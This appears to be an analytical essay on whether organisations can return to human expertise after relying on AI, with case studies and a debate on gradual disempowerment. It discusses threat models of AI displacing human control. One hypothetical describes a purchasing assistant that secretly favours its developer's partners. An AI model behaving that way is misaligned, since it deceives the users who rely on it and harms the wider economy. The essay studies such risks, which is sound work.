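*Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (Solé, Ruffini and colleagues, 2026) compares the spread of AI use to an infection. In its model, people are uncoupled from AI, coupled to it or persistently dependent on it. They move between these groups through social transmission, recovery and collective reinforcement, which together can produce tipping points and lock-in.

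The reinforcement matters because it can create a second threshold. An ordinary epidemic has only one, at one new infection per infected person. Suppose AI users become more persuasive as AI spreads, until they are five times as persuasive as the first user was. In this illustration, which is not Solé and colleagues' own model, AI use takes off when a lone user would recruit more than one other person before stopping. Once established, it lasts until the number a lone user would recruit drops below 0.64.

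Solé and colleagues suggest "cognitive immunization", or reducing transmission and making recovery easier. Less copying and faster relearning would also raise the return threshold in Lambiotte's model.

### Krakauer's population game

Krakauer, one of Solé's co-authors, built a population model in which people either learn a skill, at a fixed cost, or rely on a tool that sometimes fails. The tool fails more often when fewer people use it, which is a network effect. The model doesn't include gradual skill loss, but anyone who wants to stop relying on the tool has to bear the full cost of learning the skill.

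In one of Krakauer's examples, learning and using the skill costs 11.2 in total. Relying on the tool costs 1.6 when it works and 14 when it fails, and people are risk-averse. If everyone relies on the tool, it never fails, so nobody learns the skill. If everyone has the skill, the tool fails 60% of the time, so nobody wants to rely on it. The tipping point is when about 41% of people have the skill. Below that, the tool fails less than a quarter of the time, and the people who still have the skill gradually give it up.

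The weak point in this example is the assumption that a tool's reliability depends heavily on how many people use it. A navigation service might get worse if few drivers reported traffic jams, but a translation model doesn't make more mistakes because other users have left. For most AI tools, the failure rate probably depends much less on the number of users than it does in this example.

Krakauer concludes that a society can be trapped in dependence "even where broad competence would be preferable". His equations do not support this if we judge only by the factors they include. Universal reliance is stable only if each person is better off relying on the tool than having the skill. Having the skill leaves a person equally well off however many others have it, so whenever universal reliance is stable, it is also better for society than universal competence. Competence could be preferable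 only because of something the game leaves out, such as the harm to society if the tool failed for everyone at once.

In the extended version of Frigerio and colleagues' model, by contrast, people can be stuck in the worse state. If b is 0.6, each person produces work worth 0.65 in a population that relies on AI and 1 in a population of experts.

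## What happened when organisations withdrew from automation or AI

In the models, a profession can keep delegating to AI after AI has stopped being the better option. We can look for evidence of this in practice by studying organisations that tried to stop. Companies, hospitals and governments have all given up AI or older automation, and most of the publicly known attempts succeeded. But very few of these cases show how much harder it was to stop than to start.

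### What a return can show

Suppose a hospital starts using AI to read scans when the price falls to £200,000 a year, and the supplier later raises the price. If the hospital stops at £210,000, its thresholds for starting and stopping are close together. If it keeps paying until the price reaches £500,000, the thresholds may be far apart, or the hospital may be slow to act. A researcher could tell which only if the price stayed at, say, £300,000 long enough for the hospital to retrain its radiologists if it wanted to.

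A useful record of a withdrawal would include the AI's price and quality when the organisation adopted it and when it gave it up, and the time and money spent on each change. But news reports usually give the date of an announcement and a number of jobs.

Organisations also adopt AI by mistake. A bank may believe that a chatbot's stand-alone benefit, b, is 1.1, compared with 1 for expert staff, and later discover that it is 0.7. If the bank then goes back to its staff, its return threshold must be above 0.7, which rules out a very wide gap between its adoption and return thresholds. But the bank has mostly corrected an error. A company that knowingly kept using a chatbot worth 0.7 would be better evidence of hysteresis, but the news rarely covers companies that stay with a supplier.

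The returns we hear about are also likely to be the easy ones. Imagine that 100 hospitals want to stop using AI. Fifty have used it for a year and still have their radiologists, and 40 of these succeed within a few weeks. The other fifty have used it for ten years, and only five succeed, after three years of retraining. A researcher who collected completed returns would find 45, 40 of them quick, and might conclude that going back is easy. The data would leave out the 55 hospitals that failed and any that never tried because they thought it was hopeless.

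Some easy returns to human staff also go unrecorded. Bussewitz (2026) writes in the Associated Press article *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants…* that companies don't always publicise it when they reverse such cuts, so it is hard to know how common reversals are. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, which sells tests for recruiters, suggests that executives are embarrassed to undo cuts that their shareholders liked.

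### Companies that went back to human staff

In late July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it no longer needed 45 customer-service jobs because an AI "voice bot" was dealing with simple calls. According to ITPro, the bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union campaigned against the cuts, and the bank reversed them on 21 August. *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) reports that the reversal followed a three-week review. Staff could keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave voluntarily. The bank admitted to Information Age that it had been wrong to call the jobs unnecessary.

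The bank did not have to find new staff or retrain anyone. Its employees had not had time to forget how to answer customers' questions, so the case shows only that an organisation can reverse its decision before its staff lose their skills.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, took longer to reconsider. In February 2024 it said that AI was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service staff and that customers were equally satisfied, according to heise's *After AI offensive*. Finextra reported that Klarna's workforce had fallen from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year because it did not replace people who left. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and that the result was "lower quality", and Klarna began recruiting human agents again.

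Klarna had never stopped using human agents, though many people took the change as a return to human support. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* mentions "the few thousand human agents" it still employed through outside firms and hoped to replace with its own remote workers. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and would still not replace most people who left. ITPro reports that Siemiatkowski also said the change did not mean mass rehiring. In November 2025 Klarna said its AI assistant was doing work equivalent to that of 853 full-time agents, up from 700. It had added some people for difficult cases while delegating more work to AI overall.

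Ford had relied on automation for longer, and some of the people it needed had left. Illingworth (2026) writes in *The Work AI Handed Back* that the company spent years handing quality checks to automated systems and let go of veteran engineers who used to do them. In June 2026 Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 experienced engineers, some of them former employees. Charles Poon, a Ford vice-president, said the company had mistakenly thought that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce good cars.

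That same month, Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's study of new-car quality, for the first time in sixteen years. Whether the engineers deserve credit depends on when they started. Hong (2026) writes in *AI rebounding* that Ford hired them in June, which would be too late to improve cars that people had already bought. In Bussewitz's account, June is only when Ford announced the hiring. Ford credits both its engineers and its AI tools, which it still uses. We can't compare Ford's return to engineers with its adoption of AI, because we have no figures for how long the recruitment took or what it cost.

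### How common is rehiring?

Several surveys from 2026 suggest that many companies have reversed AI-related job cuts. In SHL's survey, 19.1% of American respondents said AI had replaced them and their employer had then asked them to return. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) gives the sample as 1,029 employed adults in the United States and 1,007 in the United Kingdom.

This figure can't be right if taken literally. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so 19.1% would be about 30 million people. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs, counted 54,836 announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025, and 121,401 in the first ten months of 2026. Companies may hide most of their AI job cuts, but the firm would have to be missing more than 99% of them for the survey figure to be right. Respondents may have counted themselves as replaced if AI took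 over some of their tasks and they were moved to another team, or they may have answered carelessly. The survey also included only people with jobs, so it left out anyone who lost their job to AI and was still looking for another.

In a July 2026 survey by the recruitment firm Robert Half, 32% of American hiring managers whose organisations had eliminated jobs because of AI said they had later reinstated the same or similar roles. Hong reports that, of the managers who had reinstated roles, 40% said the work needed institutional knowledge or context that AI could not replace, and 38% said it needed more human oversight than they had expected. But 39% mentioned rising demand, which could lead a company to hire people even if its AI was working well.

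A company that cut 200 jobs and brought back one would count in the 32%, along with a company that brought back all 200. The other 68% are even harder to interpret. They may be happy with AI, may not have noticed its faults yet, or may want to rehire but be unable to. Only the last group would support the fifth premise, and the survey does not separate it from the others. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* mentions other studies in which about a third of companies had either rehired some staff or regretted the cuts. Regret and rehiring are very different outcomes, since a company that regrets the cuts for years without rehiring might be unable to rehire.

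Rehiring a team may cost more than its original wage bill. In SHL's survey, 51% of those whose employer had asked them back wanted a substantial pay rise, and 42% wanted written guarantees of job security. If the firm in the earlier example, whose team cost £1.0 million, had to pay everyone 20% more, it would go back to employing people when the price of AI reached £1.4 million rather than £1.2 million.

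Employers may not agree to these demands, though. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced, and paying them less* (Stan, 2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Forrester that companies will quietly reverse half of their AI layoffs by hiring abroad or at lower pay. Returning to human work would then cost less, but the new staff would lack the old team's knowledge. Even if some employers are rehiring, AI-related job cuts more than doubled between 2025 and 2026.

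### Older machines and contracts

AI is too new for anyone to have relied on it for decades and then given it up, but voting machines have a longer history. After the disputed presidential election of 2000, Congress paid American states to replace their punch-card machines. Many bought touchscreen machines that kept no paper record, so nobody could check whether the software had miscounted. Security researchers objected, and states gradually went back to paper. Chris Krebs, who led the federal cybersecurity agency in 2020, said that 95% of that year's votes had a paper record, up from 82% in 2016, though some of the increase came from postal voting during the pandemic.

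Some US states replaced paperless voting machines much faster than others. Virginia's elections board banned them in September 2017, two months before a state election, and the 20 or so cities and counties that still used them switched in time. Maryland's legislature voted for paper in 2007, but it was not in use statewide until 2016, mainly because of arguments over money. In 2013, an observer might have concluded that Maryland was unable to switch.

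Georgia's spending allows a rough comparison between the cost of adopting paperless voting machines and the cost of replacing them. The state paid about $54 million for paperless machines in 2002 and about $107 million in 2019 for machines that print a paper ballot, an increase of about 40% after inflation. But it bought many more machines the second time, so this is weak evidence that returning to paper was harder than leaving it. The paper ballots let people check the result, but Georgia, like Virginia and Maryland, kept using scanners to count the votes rather than returning to hand counting.

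By 2006, about 90% of Dutch voters used one make of electronic voting machine, and voting machines of some kind had been legal in the Netherlands for four decades. Campaigners then showed that they could tamper with the machines, and the government withdrew its approval in 2007. In the European election of June 2009, Dutch voters marked paper ballots with red pencils and election workers counted them by hand. Germany's constitutional court ruled against similar machines that year, and voters there also went back to paper.

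People can learn to count ballots in an evening, so decades without practice did little harm. The Dutch case is evidence that long reliance doesn't always make return difficult, but it is much less reassuring about work such as diagnosis, which takes years to learn.

Shops have been able to remove self-checkouts quickly for a similar reason. Booths, a supermarket chain in northern England, said in 2023 that it would remove them from all but two of its 28 shops. Dollar General, an American discount chain, had them in more than 14,000 stores at the start of 2024 and had removed them from about 12,000 by the end of May because of theft and mistakes at the checkout. Its staff already knew how to use a till, and new cashiers need little training. The main cost of returning was cashiers' wages, which the company had also paid before it installed the machines.

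#### Taking services back from contractors

Local governments often give work to outside companies and later take it back. In *Privatization and Its Reverse* (2004), Amir Hefetz and Mildred Warner used surveys to track the same American local governments over time. Between 1992 and 1997, governments contracted out 18% of their services on average and took 11% back in-house. In later work, Hefetz and Warner found that between 1997 and 2002, governments newly contracted out 12% and took back 18%. Common reasons for taking services back were poor quality and disappointing savings.

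This is one of the few records that cover many organisations and moves in both directions, and it suggests that outsourcing is often reversible. But when a city contracts out rubbish collection, people still drive the lorries, and the city can hire them if it later ends the contract. A city that had used autonomous lorries for twenty years would have no such drivers to hire. Some governments that outsource a service also keep part of it in-house, which preserves expertise and lets them compare costs.

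*Automating Public Services* (2022), by Joanna Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab, identifies 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand paused or cancelled, often because the systems did not work well or because of protests and court cases. The catalogue includes only paused or cancelled systems, so it can't show what share of agencies unhappy with a system manage to stop using it.

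A human alternative is often ready when a government stops using an algorithm. In August 2020, England's exams regulator used an algorithm to adjust A-level grades after the pandemic had closed exam halls. It withdrew the results four days after publishing them and let students have the grades their teachers had already submitted.

From 2015 until late 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme estimated people's welfare debts by averaging their annual income. The government later agreed to repay hundreds of thousands of people. The scheme had increased the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, more than employees could have checked by hand. When the averaging ended, the agency could go back to human investigation only because it could pursue fewer debts. It would be much harder for an emergency department to reduce its caseload in this way.

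#### Navigating by the stars

The US Naval Academy stopped teaching its detailed course on celestial navigation in 1998, when GPS had made it seem unnecessary. It resumed lessons in 2015 because of fears that an enemy could disrupt GPS. Most officers who graduated in between had probably had little practice with a sextant. But the US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for commercial ships, had never stopped teaching the subject.

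This return came 17 years after the course ended, long enough for an organisation to lose much of the expertise. Midshipmen learned only the basics, as a backup, and ships went on using GPS. An organisation can restore a skill for emergencies long before it would be sensible, or even possible, to use it every day.

### Withdrawals that nobody chose

A regulator's ban affects organisations that would find it hard to give up AI as well as those that would find it easy, so forced withdrawals avoid part of the selection problem. They can show how well people cope without AI, but not when people would have chosen to stop using it.

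A long ban could test for two stable states if somebody tracked whether people went back to AI afterwards. Suppose translators rely on AI with a b of 0.6, and a court bans it for a year, long enough for them to regain their skill. In Lambiotte's basic model, they would keep working unaided after the ban, even though the AI was the same as before, because experts do not give up their own work for something worth 0.6. If they all went straight back to using it, this would suggest that the AI was better than expert work, that a network effect pulled them back, or that a year was too short to relearn their skill.

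#### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 and lifted the ban in late April. In an early analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that the ban roughly halved the chance that a programmer with a listed employer or other affiliation would release software on a given day, from about 2.4% to 1.2%. The effect lasted two working days.

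Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different conclusion. It compared the public work of more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Programmers in Austria, France and Spain served as the comparison group.

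The ban had no significant overall effect on how much work Italian programmers produced. Less experienced users (those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later) became slightly more productive. Their chance of doing some productive work on a given day rose by about two percentage points, from an average of 23%, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Experienced users closed fewer "issues" (reported bugs and requests). Their chance of closing one on a given day fell by 0.8 percentage points, from an average of 2.0%. This is a large relative drop, but the evidence for it is fairly weak.

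ChatGPT may have been distracting beginners or wasting their time with its mistakes. Either way, the result doesn't suggest that programmers had become dependent on it. But ChatGPT had been available for only four months, which is little time to lose a skill. GitHub Copilot, which was better suited to programming, remained available throughout the ban, and Italians could get round the ban with a virtual private network. Programmers now also delegate much larger tasks than they did in 2023, so the Italian result is a poor guide to what a ban would do today.

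#### Outages

An outage removes AI without warning for everyone who uses that service. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* that people traded fewer shares while ChatGPT was down. This suggests that some investors relied on it, but they could wait a few hours to trade. Most work that people do with a chatbot can also wait. Like the failures of the support agents' software, these outages show how people manage at their current level of skill, not whether they could work without AI permanently.

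#### Hospitals without computers

Hospitals that lose their computers in a cyberattack usually have to keep working without them. Staff write notes, order tests and track medicines on paper, often for weeks. After criminals attacked Ireland's health service in May 2021, the service took about four months to get almost all of its systems working again. Hospitals stayed open but cancelled many appointments.

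*Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) studies how ransomware attacks harmed American hospitals and patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. In the first week of an attack, hospitals treated 17% to 25% fewer patients. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, the death rate rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100.

Lack of practice with paper is only one possible reason for these deaths. Staff also lost access to test results, patients' histories and some equipment, which would have been a problem even for an expert in paper records. Many younger doctors had probably never worked without a computer, but the study can't separate the effect of this from the other problems. Attackers also choose their targets, and may prefer hospitals with weak security.

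The hospitals went back to electronic records as soon as their systems worked again. This was probably a choice, because electronic records are more useful than paper for most of what a hospital does, and staff would presumably prefer them even if they had perfect paper skills. The attacks show that suddenly returning to paper can kill people even when a slow return might have been safe. A radiology department that lost its AI overnight could face the same problem, whereas one that phased it out over a year could first reduce its bookings and retrain its staff.

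### When the Pentagon gave up Claude

The US military's dispute with Anthropic appears to have led to a planned change of AI provider rather than a large-scale withdrawal from AI. Anthropic's model, Claude, had been cleared for classified work in late 2024. The company wanted to stop the military from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. In late February 2026, the government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). By then, Claude was widely embedded in military systems, Fortune (2026) noted.

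A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on secure networks, told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models" (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). Getting security approval for replacements, rebuilding the software connected to Claude and retraining the people who used it would be slower. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes and miss the different ones made by the new model.

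*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of this classified work to other models and expected to finish by the end of the month. That would be about seven months after Hegseth's order. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the blacklisting (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

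The Pentagon replaced Claude with OpenAI's ChatGPT, xAI's Grok and other models rather than giving the work back to people. Emil Michael, who was in charge of the move, said the military's mistake had been to depend on a single model. Another official told Vincent about a new rule that required some staff to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in.

The seven months therefore measure how long it takes an organisation with strict security rules to change supplier. Returning to human analysts would also have required people who could read the same amount of intelligence unaided, and nobody appears to have planned for that. The case suggests that such returns might stay rare because an organisation unhappy with its AI can usually try another one first.

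### How the cases compare

The cases differ in how long people had relied on the technology, how much of their expertise remained and how much work they took back.

| Case | Time in use | Trigger | Time to return | Remaining expertise | How complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | Weeks | Union pressure and a mistaken forecast | About a month | Staff had not left | Bank kept the jobs and the bot |
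| Klarna | 15 months before it changed course | Lower quality | No clear end point | Thousands of outsourced agents | A few more people, more AI |
| Ford quality checks | Years | Poor results | Not published | Veterans it could hire or promote | Partial, AI still in use |
| US paperless voting | Up to about 15 years | Security | Two months in parts of Virginia, nine years in Maryland | Paper still in use elsewhere | Paper records, machine counting |
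| Dutch voting machines | Decades | Security | Under two years | Task easy to relearn | People count by hand |
| Dollar General self-checkouts | A few years | Theft and mistakes | Months | Staff could use tills | Most stores that had them |
| Naval Academy navigation | 17 years without the course | Fear of losing GPS | Not published | Another academy still taught it | Backup only |
| Italy's ChatGPT ban | Four months | Regulator | Immediate | Skills probably intact | Other AI tools available |
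| Hospitals after cyberattacks | Years | Criminals | Immediate, at lower capacity | Mixed | Temporary |
| Pentagon and Claude | Over a year | Dispute over permitted uses | About seven months to change supplier | Not tested | Other AI took over |

None of these cases meets the test for hysteresis, because nobody measured the stand-alone benefit at both adoption and return. In most of them, the organisation could also still call on people with the necessary skill. The main exception is the Dutch election workers, whose task was easy.

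For organisations that have used AI for only a year or two, the evidence points against the fifth premise, that return is far harder than adoption. They can bring people back within weeks or months if their former staff, or others like them, are still available. The models predict roughly this for people who have not yet lost much skill.

There is almost no evidence about what happens when organisations withdraw from AI after relying on it for longer periods for difficult work. The accountants who lost their automated system are a similar case, but that system was not AI. Britain's struggle to rebuild its submarine workforce shows that recovery can take many years once experts have gone, though they left because of a lack of orders. To test the premise properly, researchers would need to follow organisations from the day they adopt AI, including those that want to stop using it but fail to.

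## When a hard return matters and what makes it easier

Nearly all the organisations that gave up AI or older automation had a reason to, such as poor results, theft or a court ruling. Few people would take the trouble to replace a tool that still worked better than they could. A hard return therefore matters only if something could make people want to go back.

In the basic models, people can get stuck in the worse state only when the stand-alone benefit, b, is between the return threshold and the adoption threshold of 1. For tasks where AI already outperforms experts, hysteresis does no harm unless b later falls.

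### What could lower the benefit

A price rise is the most obvious reason to stop using AI, but it might have to be very large. Suppose AI-assisted translation is worth 1.3 before anyone pays for the AI, and the supplier charges 0.1, so b is 1.2. If the supplier triples its price, b falls to 1, and a fully skilled translator would do equally well with or without AI. In Lambiotte's example, where the return threshold was 0.32, a population that had lost its skill would keep paying until the price reached 0.98. A supplier with no rivals could therefore charge a dependent profession more than three times as much as a skilled one, so losing the skill would cost the profession money even if it never tried to stop using AI.

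People can't choose whether to use AI during an outage, so the thresholds don't apply. The harm depends on how well people work unaided and whether the work can wait. If b is 1.2 and the AI fails for five of the year's 250 working days, a fully skilled translator loses 0.4% of a year's expert work, and one with a skill of 0.2 loses 2%. A translation agency could absorb either loss. An emergency department could not spread the loss over the year, because patients who arrive during the outage need treatment that day.

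Sanctions can last much longer. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them about a week later, after Nayara went to court. Those services were not AI, and Nayara could use an Indian email provider in the meantime, whereas a country that lost access to every capable AI system at once would have no alternative provider.

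People might also discover that a system is unsafe, or that it serves someone else's ends. Suppose a popular purchasing assistant secretly favours its developer's business partners. If each firm still saves money by using it, b stays high for every user, even though the economy as a whole suffers. In models where people copy whatever works for their colleagues, nobody would stop using the assistant. A government would have to make them stop, and it would need to know whether they could cope without it.

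### Skills that nobody needs back

Few engineers can now use a slide rule, and nobody is trying to revive the skill. The pocket calculators that replaced slide rules are cheap, many companies make them, and they keep working if the manufacturer closes. Their effect on arithmetic also seems to have been smaller than many teachers feared. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* and found that students who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept up their pencil-and-paper skills, except in the fourth grade (about age nine or ten).

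Someone who uses a calculator still needs to notice when an answer is absurd. A shopkeeper who types 1,900 instead of 190 can catch the mistake without being able to do long division. Checking takes much less skill than doing the arithmetic that the calculator replaced.

Lift operators are a more complete example, because the occupation almost disappeared. An operator had to stop the car level with the floor by hand, which took practice. In 1945, when New York's operators went on strike, many office workers could not get to their desks. Automatic lifts later made the skill unnecessary. According to the economist James Bessen, lift operator was the only one of about 270 occupations in the 1950 US census that automation had eliminated by 2010.

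Society has lost the ability to operate lifts by hand and may never recover it, but this does no harm because it has kept the people who can inspect, repair and replace them. If a modern lift breaks down, a former operator would be no help, so its owner calls a mechanic and people take the stairs.

### When nobody can check the system

A court that could no longer judge without AI would be in a worse position than a radiology department that could no longer read scans without it. A biopsy eventually shows whether a radiologist was right about a tumour, but it is mostly other judges who determine whether a judge was right about a contract. If they all relied on AI, the court would have lost its main way of finding out whether the AI's judgements were any good, and so whether it should return to judging without AI.

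Checking an AI system takes far fewer people than replacing it, if those people are skilled. Suppose a ministry uses AI to decide 100,000 disability claims a year, and a caseworker needs two hours to decide one unaided. Replacing the AI would take about 125 caseworkers. To check it, a few caseworkers could decide a random sample of claims unaided and count how often they disagreed with the AI.

Now suppose an update raises the AI's error rate on claims from 5% to 8%. The table shows how large a yearly sample the ministry needs for an 80% chance of detecting the change from one year to the next, by the usual statistical standard.

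| Caseworkers' own error rate | Share of claims on which they disagree with the AI | Claims to check each year | Caseworkers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Rises from 5% to 8% | 1,100 | 1.3 |
| 10% | Rises from 14% to 16.4% | 3,500 | 4.4 |
| 30% | Rises from 32% to 33.2% | 24,000 | 30 |

Caseworkers who are wrong 30% of the time disagree with the AI so often because of their own mistakes that its extra mistakes are hard to detect. The ministry would need almost a quarter of its old workforce just to notice the problem. The table also assumes that caseworkers and the AI make mistakes independently. If the caseworkers had learned the job from the AI, they would probably share some of its errors, and checking their decisions against the AI's would not reveal those errors.

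A complaints procedure will not necessarily reveal the problem either. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which imagines government in about 2049, describes "legitimacy laundering". People can object to automated decisions, but the auditors who appear to review their objections are also AI systems, and almost no objection succeeds. The procedure makes the institution look accountable, which helps it to delegate even more. The scenario is hypothetical, but a ministry whose own staff had 30% error rates would have little ability to counter it.

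### Losing the power to insist

Finding a fault is of little use without the power to make someone act on it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could take this power away without any system seizing control.

Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them. A government that needs its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to listen to them, and a company whose staff can strike has a reason to pay them properly. These reasons weaken if AI does the work. AI could also produce most of what people read and watch, and could make further delegation seem normal. Officials might rely on it to draft laws and run departments. Each of these changes would make the others harder to resist, although each might look like a sensible saving at the time.

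This loop can occur without anyone losing a skill. A translator who can still translate perfectly without AI has little bargaining power if clients no longer need translators. People who wanted to restore their influence would need influence to do it, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be permanent.

*Policy myopia* describes a similar idea, a "reversibility threshold" beyond which ordinary institutions can no longer rebuild human capacity. In its account, the threshold depends on how fast AI improves, how deeply institutions delegate to it and which parts of them lose their expertise. It leaves the threshold's location as a research question, so the concept does not show how close institutions are to it.

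### Does legal authority keep the way open?

People would still have their legal rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate structure for holding AI agents liable, argues that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

Tom Davidson, who studies AI risk, makes a related argument in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. The people who run the leading states and AI companies hold formal power, and if their AI is honest with them, it will warn them before they lose that power. They are few enough that they should be able to coordinate. Davidson accepts that most citizens could lose influence, but thinks a small elite would then hold power. He guesses that this, or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals, is ten times more likely than every human losing power to AI that does what its developers intended.

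In a comment titled *Also very rough response*, Kulveit answers that people can keep formal power after losing real power. British officials still collect taxes in the name of His Majesty, who has almost no say in how they do it or what happens to the money. Kulveit expects a state's AI systems to serve the state as an institution, with the people nominally in charge mostly approving what the systems produce.

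Another commenter objects that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, Parliament overthrew James II, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to their predecessors. This is a fair objection to the idea that power just fades, but the example still shows that an office can keep its legal form long after its holder has lost control, and that regaining control can then be impossible in practice.

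Legal authority to stop using AI also does not provide the staff to replace it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that an organisation can keep its authority over a system yet have no workable alternative to it. The minister in the earlier example could order the ministry to stop using AI this afternoon, but disability payments would stop unless 125 caseworkers were available tomorrow morning. Sienicki and Sienicki also stress that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may still have other options and institutions that can change course.

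### Resistance, competition and spare talent

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose their jobs or their autonomy may organise, and their resistance could slow or reverse the trend. Jedlička mentions the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, though he accepts that their direct effect was often short-lived. American screenwriters did better in 2023, when their strike won limits on how studios could use AI.

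The screenwriters' success also supports part of Kulveit's argument, since the studios still needed them. A strike by people whose work AI already did would have been much weaker. Jedlička also expects resistance from workers and firms whose income depends on AI, who may form a powerful group that defends it. A profession that waited too long to withdraw might have to persuade these people as well as retrain its own members.

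Countries will probably adopt AI at different speeds because their laws and institutions differ. Jedlička uses this to argue against a single worldwide slide into disempowerment. A country that delegates less could also keep experts whom other countries might later need, just as the yard in Barrow needed help from American submarine builders. This helps only if the countries that delegate less have enough experts to spare and are willing to share them.

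Competition could reward human expertise in the same way. If clients became unhappy with AI translations, an agency that still had skilled translators could win their business, and its rivals would have a reason to copy it. This works when clients can recognise better work, but competition would not help with the purchasing assistant, which benefits each firm while harming others. And if every agency had lost its skills, the first to rebuild them would have to pay for the training while its rivals waited.

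Davidson thinks governments could deal with such problems by regulating a fairly small number of AI companies. One of Kulveit's co-authors replies that competitors who would all gain from cooperating still have to agree on how to divide the gains, and that some people would accept losing control later in return for wealth now. Each view seems right in some cases. Regulators could fairly easily make one country's hospitals keep their radiologists in practice, but they would find it much harder to persuade rival armies to keep slower human analysts.

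Davidson also argues that society can respond to gradual problems as they appear, when it will understand them better. Hysteresis would weaken this argument. Waiting is sensible if withdrawal would be about as hard in 2035 as in 2027, but if experienced staff retire in between, it could become much harder. That change would be hard to notice because AI-assisted work might be improving all the time.

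Davidson's last point is that handing decisions to AI could be good for people if the AI has their interests at heart. Humans can be selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand over control might be "a grave mistake". But because we can't be certain that a system will stay reliable and well-intentioned, being able to withdraw is worth something even if we never do it, and we have to decide how much to give up to keep that option.

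### Making it easier to relearn

Helping people relearn faster is the surest way to raise the return threshold. Lambiotte suggests training people who go back to unaided work.

A subsidy can also make the return easier, even if it doesn't speed up learning. A worker who plans ahead, recovers skill at 0.3 a year (the rate used earlier) and discounts the future by 10% a year returns to unaided work when b falls below 0.75. If the government pays half the difference between this worker's output and an expert's until they are fully skilled again, the threshold rises to about 0.88. For a worker who discounts the future by 30% a year, it rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Taxpayers would bear part of the cost, so the subsidy makes sense only if they also benefit from the return, for example because it keeps the supplier's prices down.

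Another approach is to design tools that keep their users thinking. Lambiotte expects such tools to delay lock-in but leave the thresholds where they are. In the simulations, a period of low prices trapped people after about 16 weeks, or 21 weeks when skills faded half as fast. The delay gives a profession more time to notice what is happening, but doesn't make it easier to return after the skills have gone.

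A tool that stopped skill decline partway would also raise the return threshold, because people who gave it up would still have some skill. Bastani and colleagues tested tutoring software that gave students hints instead of answers. Such software might limit skill decline in adults, but the experiment lasted only four sessions and tested people who were still learning.

### Practising without AI

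Required practice addresses both problems, since people who regularly work without AI keep more of their skill and can teach others. Based on a simulation, Park and colleagues say that doing a fifth of tasks without AI would preserve most of human capability, but their own figures don't support the word "most".

The simulations modelled 100 people who could use an AI with a capability of 0.9, on a scale where a perfect human scores 1. Without compulsory practice, average skill settled at 0.16. When people had to work unaided one day in five, it settled at 0.31, which is 92% higher but still less than a third of full skill. People got some practice even when it wasn't compulsory, because the AI failed 5% of the time.

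Park and colleagues estimate that people lose about 20% of their output on practice days. But if work is worth 0.9 with AI and 0.31 without it, they would lose about two thirds. The last column of the table applies this reasoning to each amount of practice, for tasks that the AI could do.

| Work done without AI | Average skill in the simulation | Overall output lost |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.16 | None |
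| 10% | 0.22 | 8% |
| 20% | 0.31 | 13% |
| 30% | 0.42 | 16% |
| 40% | 0.53 | 17% |

By this estimate, doubling practice from 20% to 40% adds only four percentage points to the loss, because people become much better at the work. A little practice might sacrifice a good deal of output and still leave people unable to cope. However, the simulation assumes that people with little skill learn very slowly, which exaggerates this effect for former experts.

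If existing skill doesn't affect learning, the share of skill preserved depends on how fast skill returns during practice compared with how fast it fades during AI use. When the speeds are equal, practising 20% of the time preserves 20% of the skill. To preserve more than half with the same amount of practice, skill has to return more than four times as fast as it fades. That is plausible for former experts, who often relearn quickly, but nobody has measured it for the kinds of judgement that people now delegate to AI.

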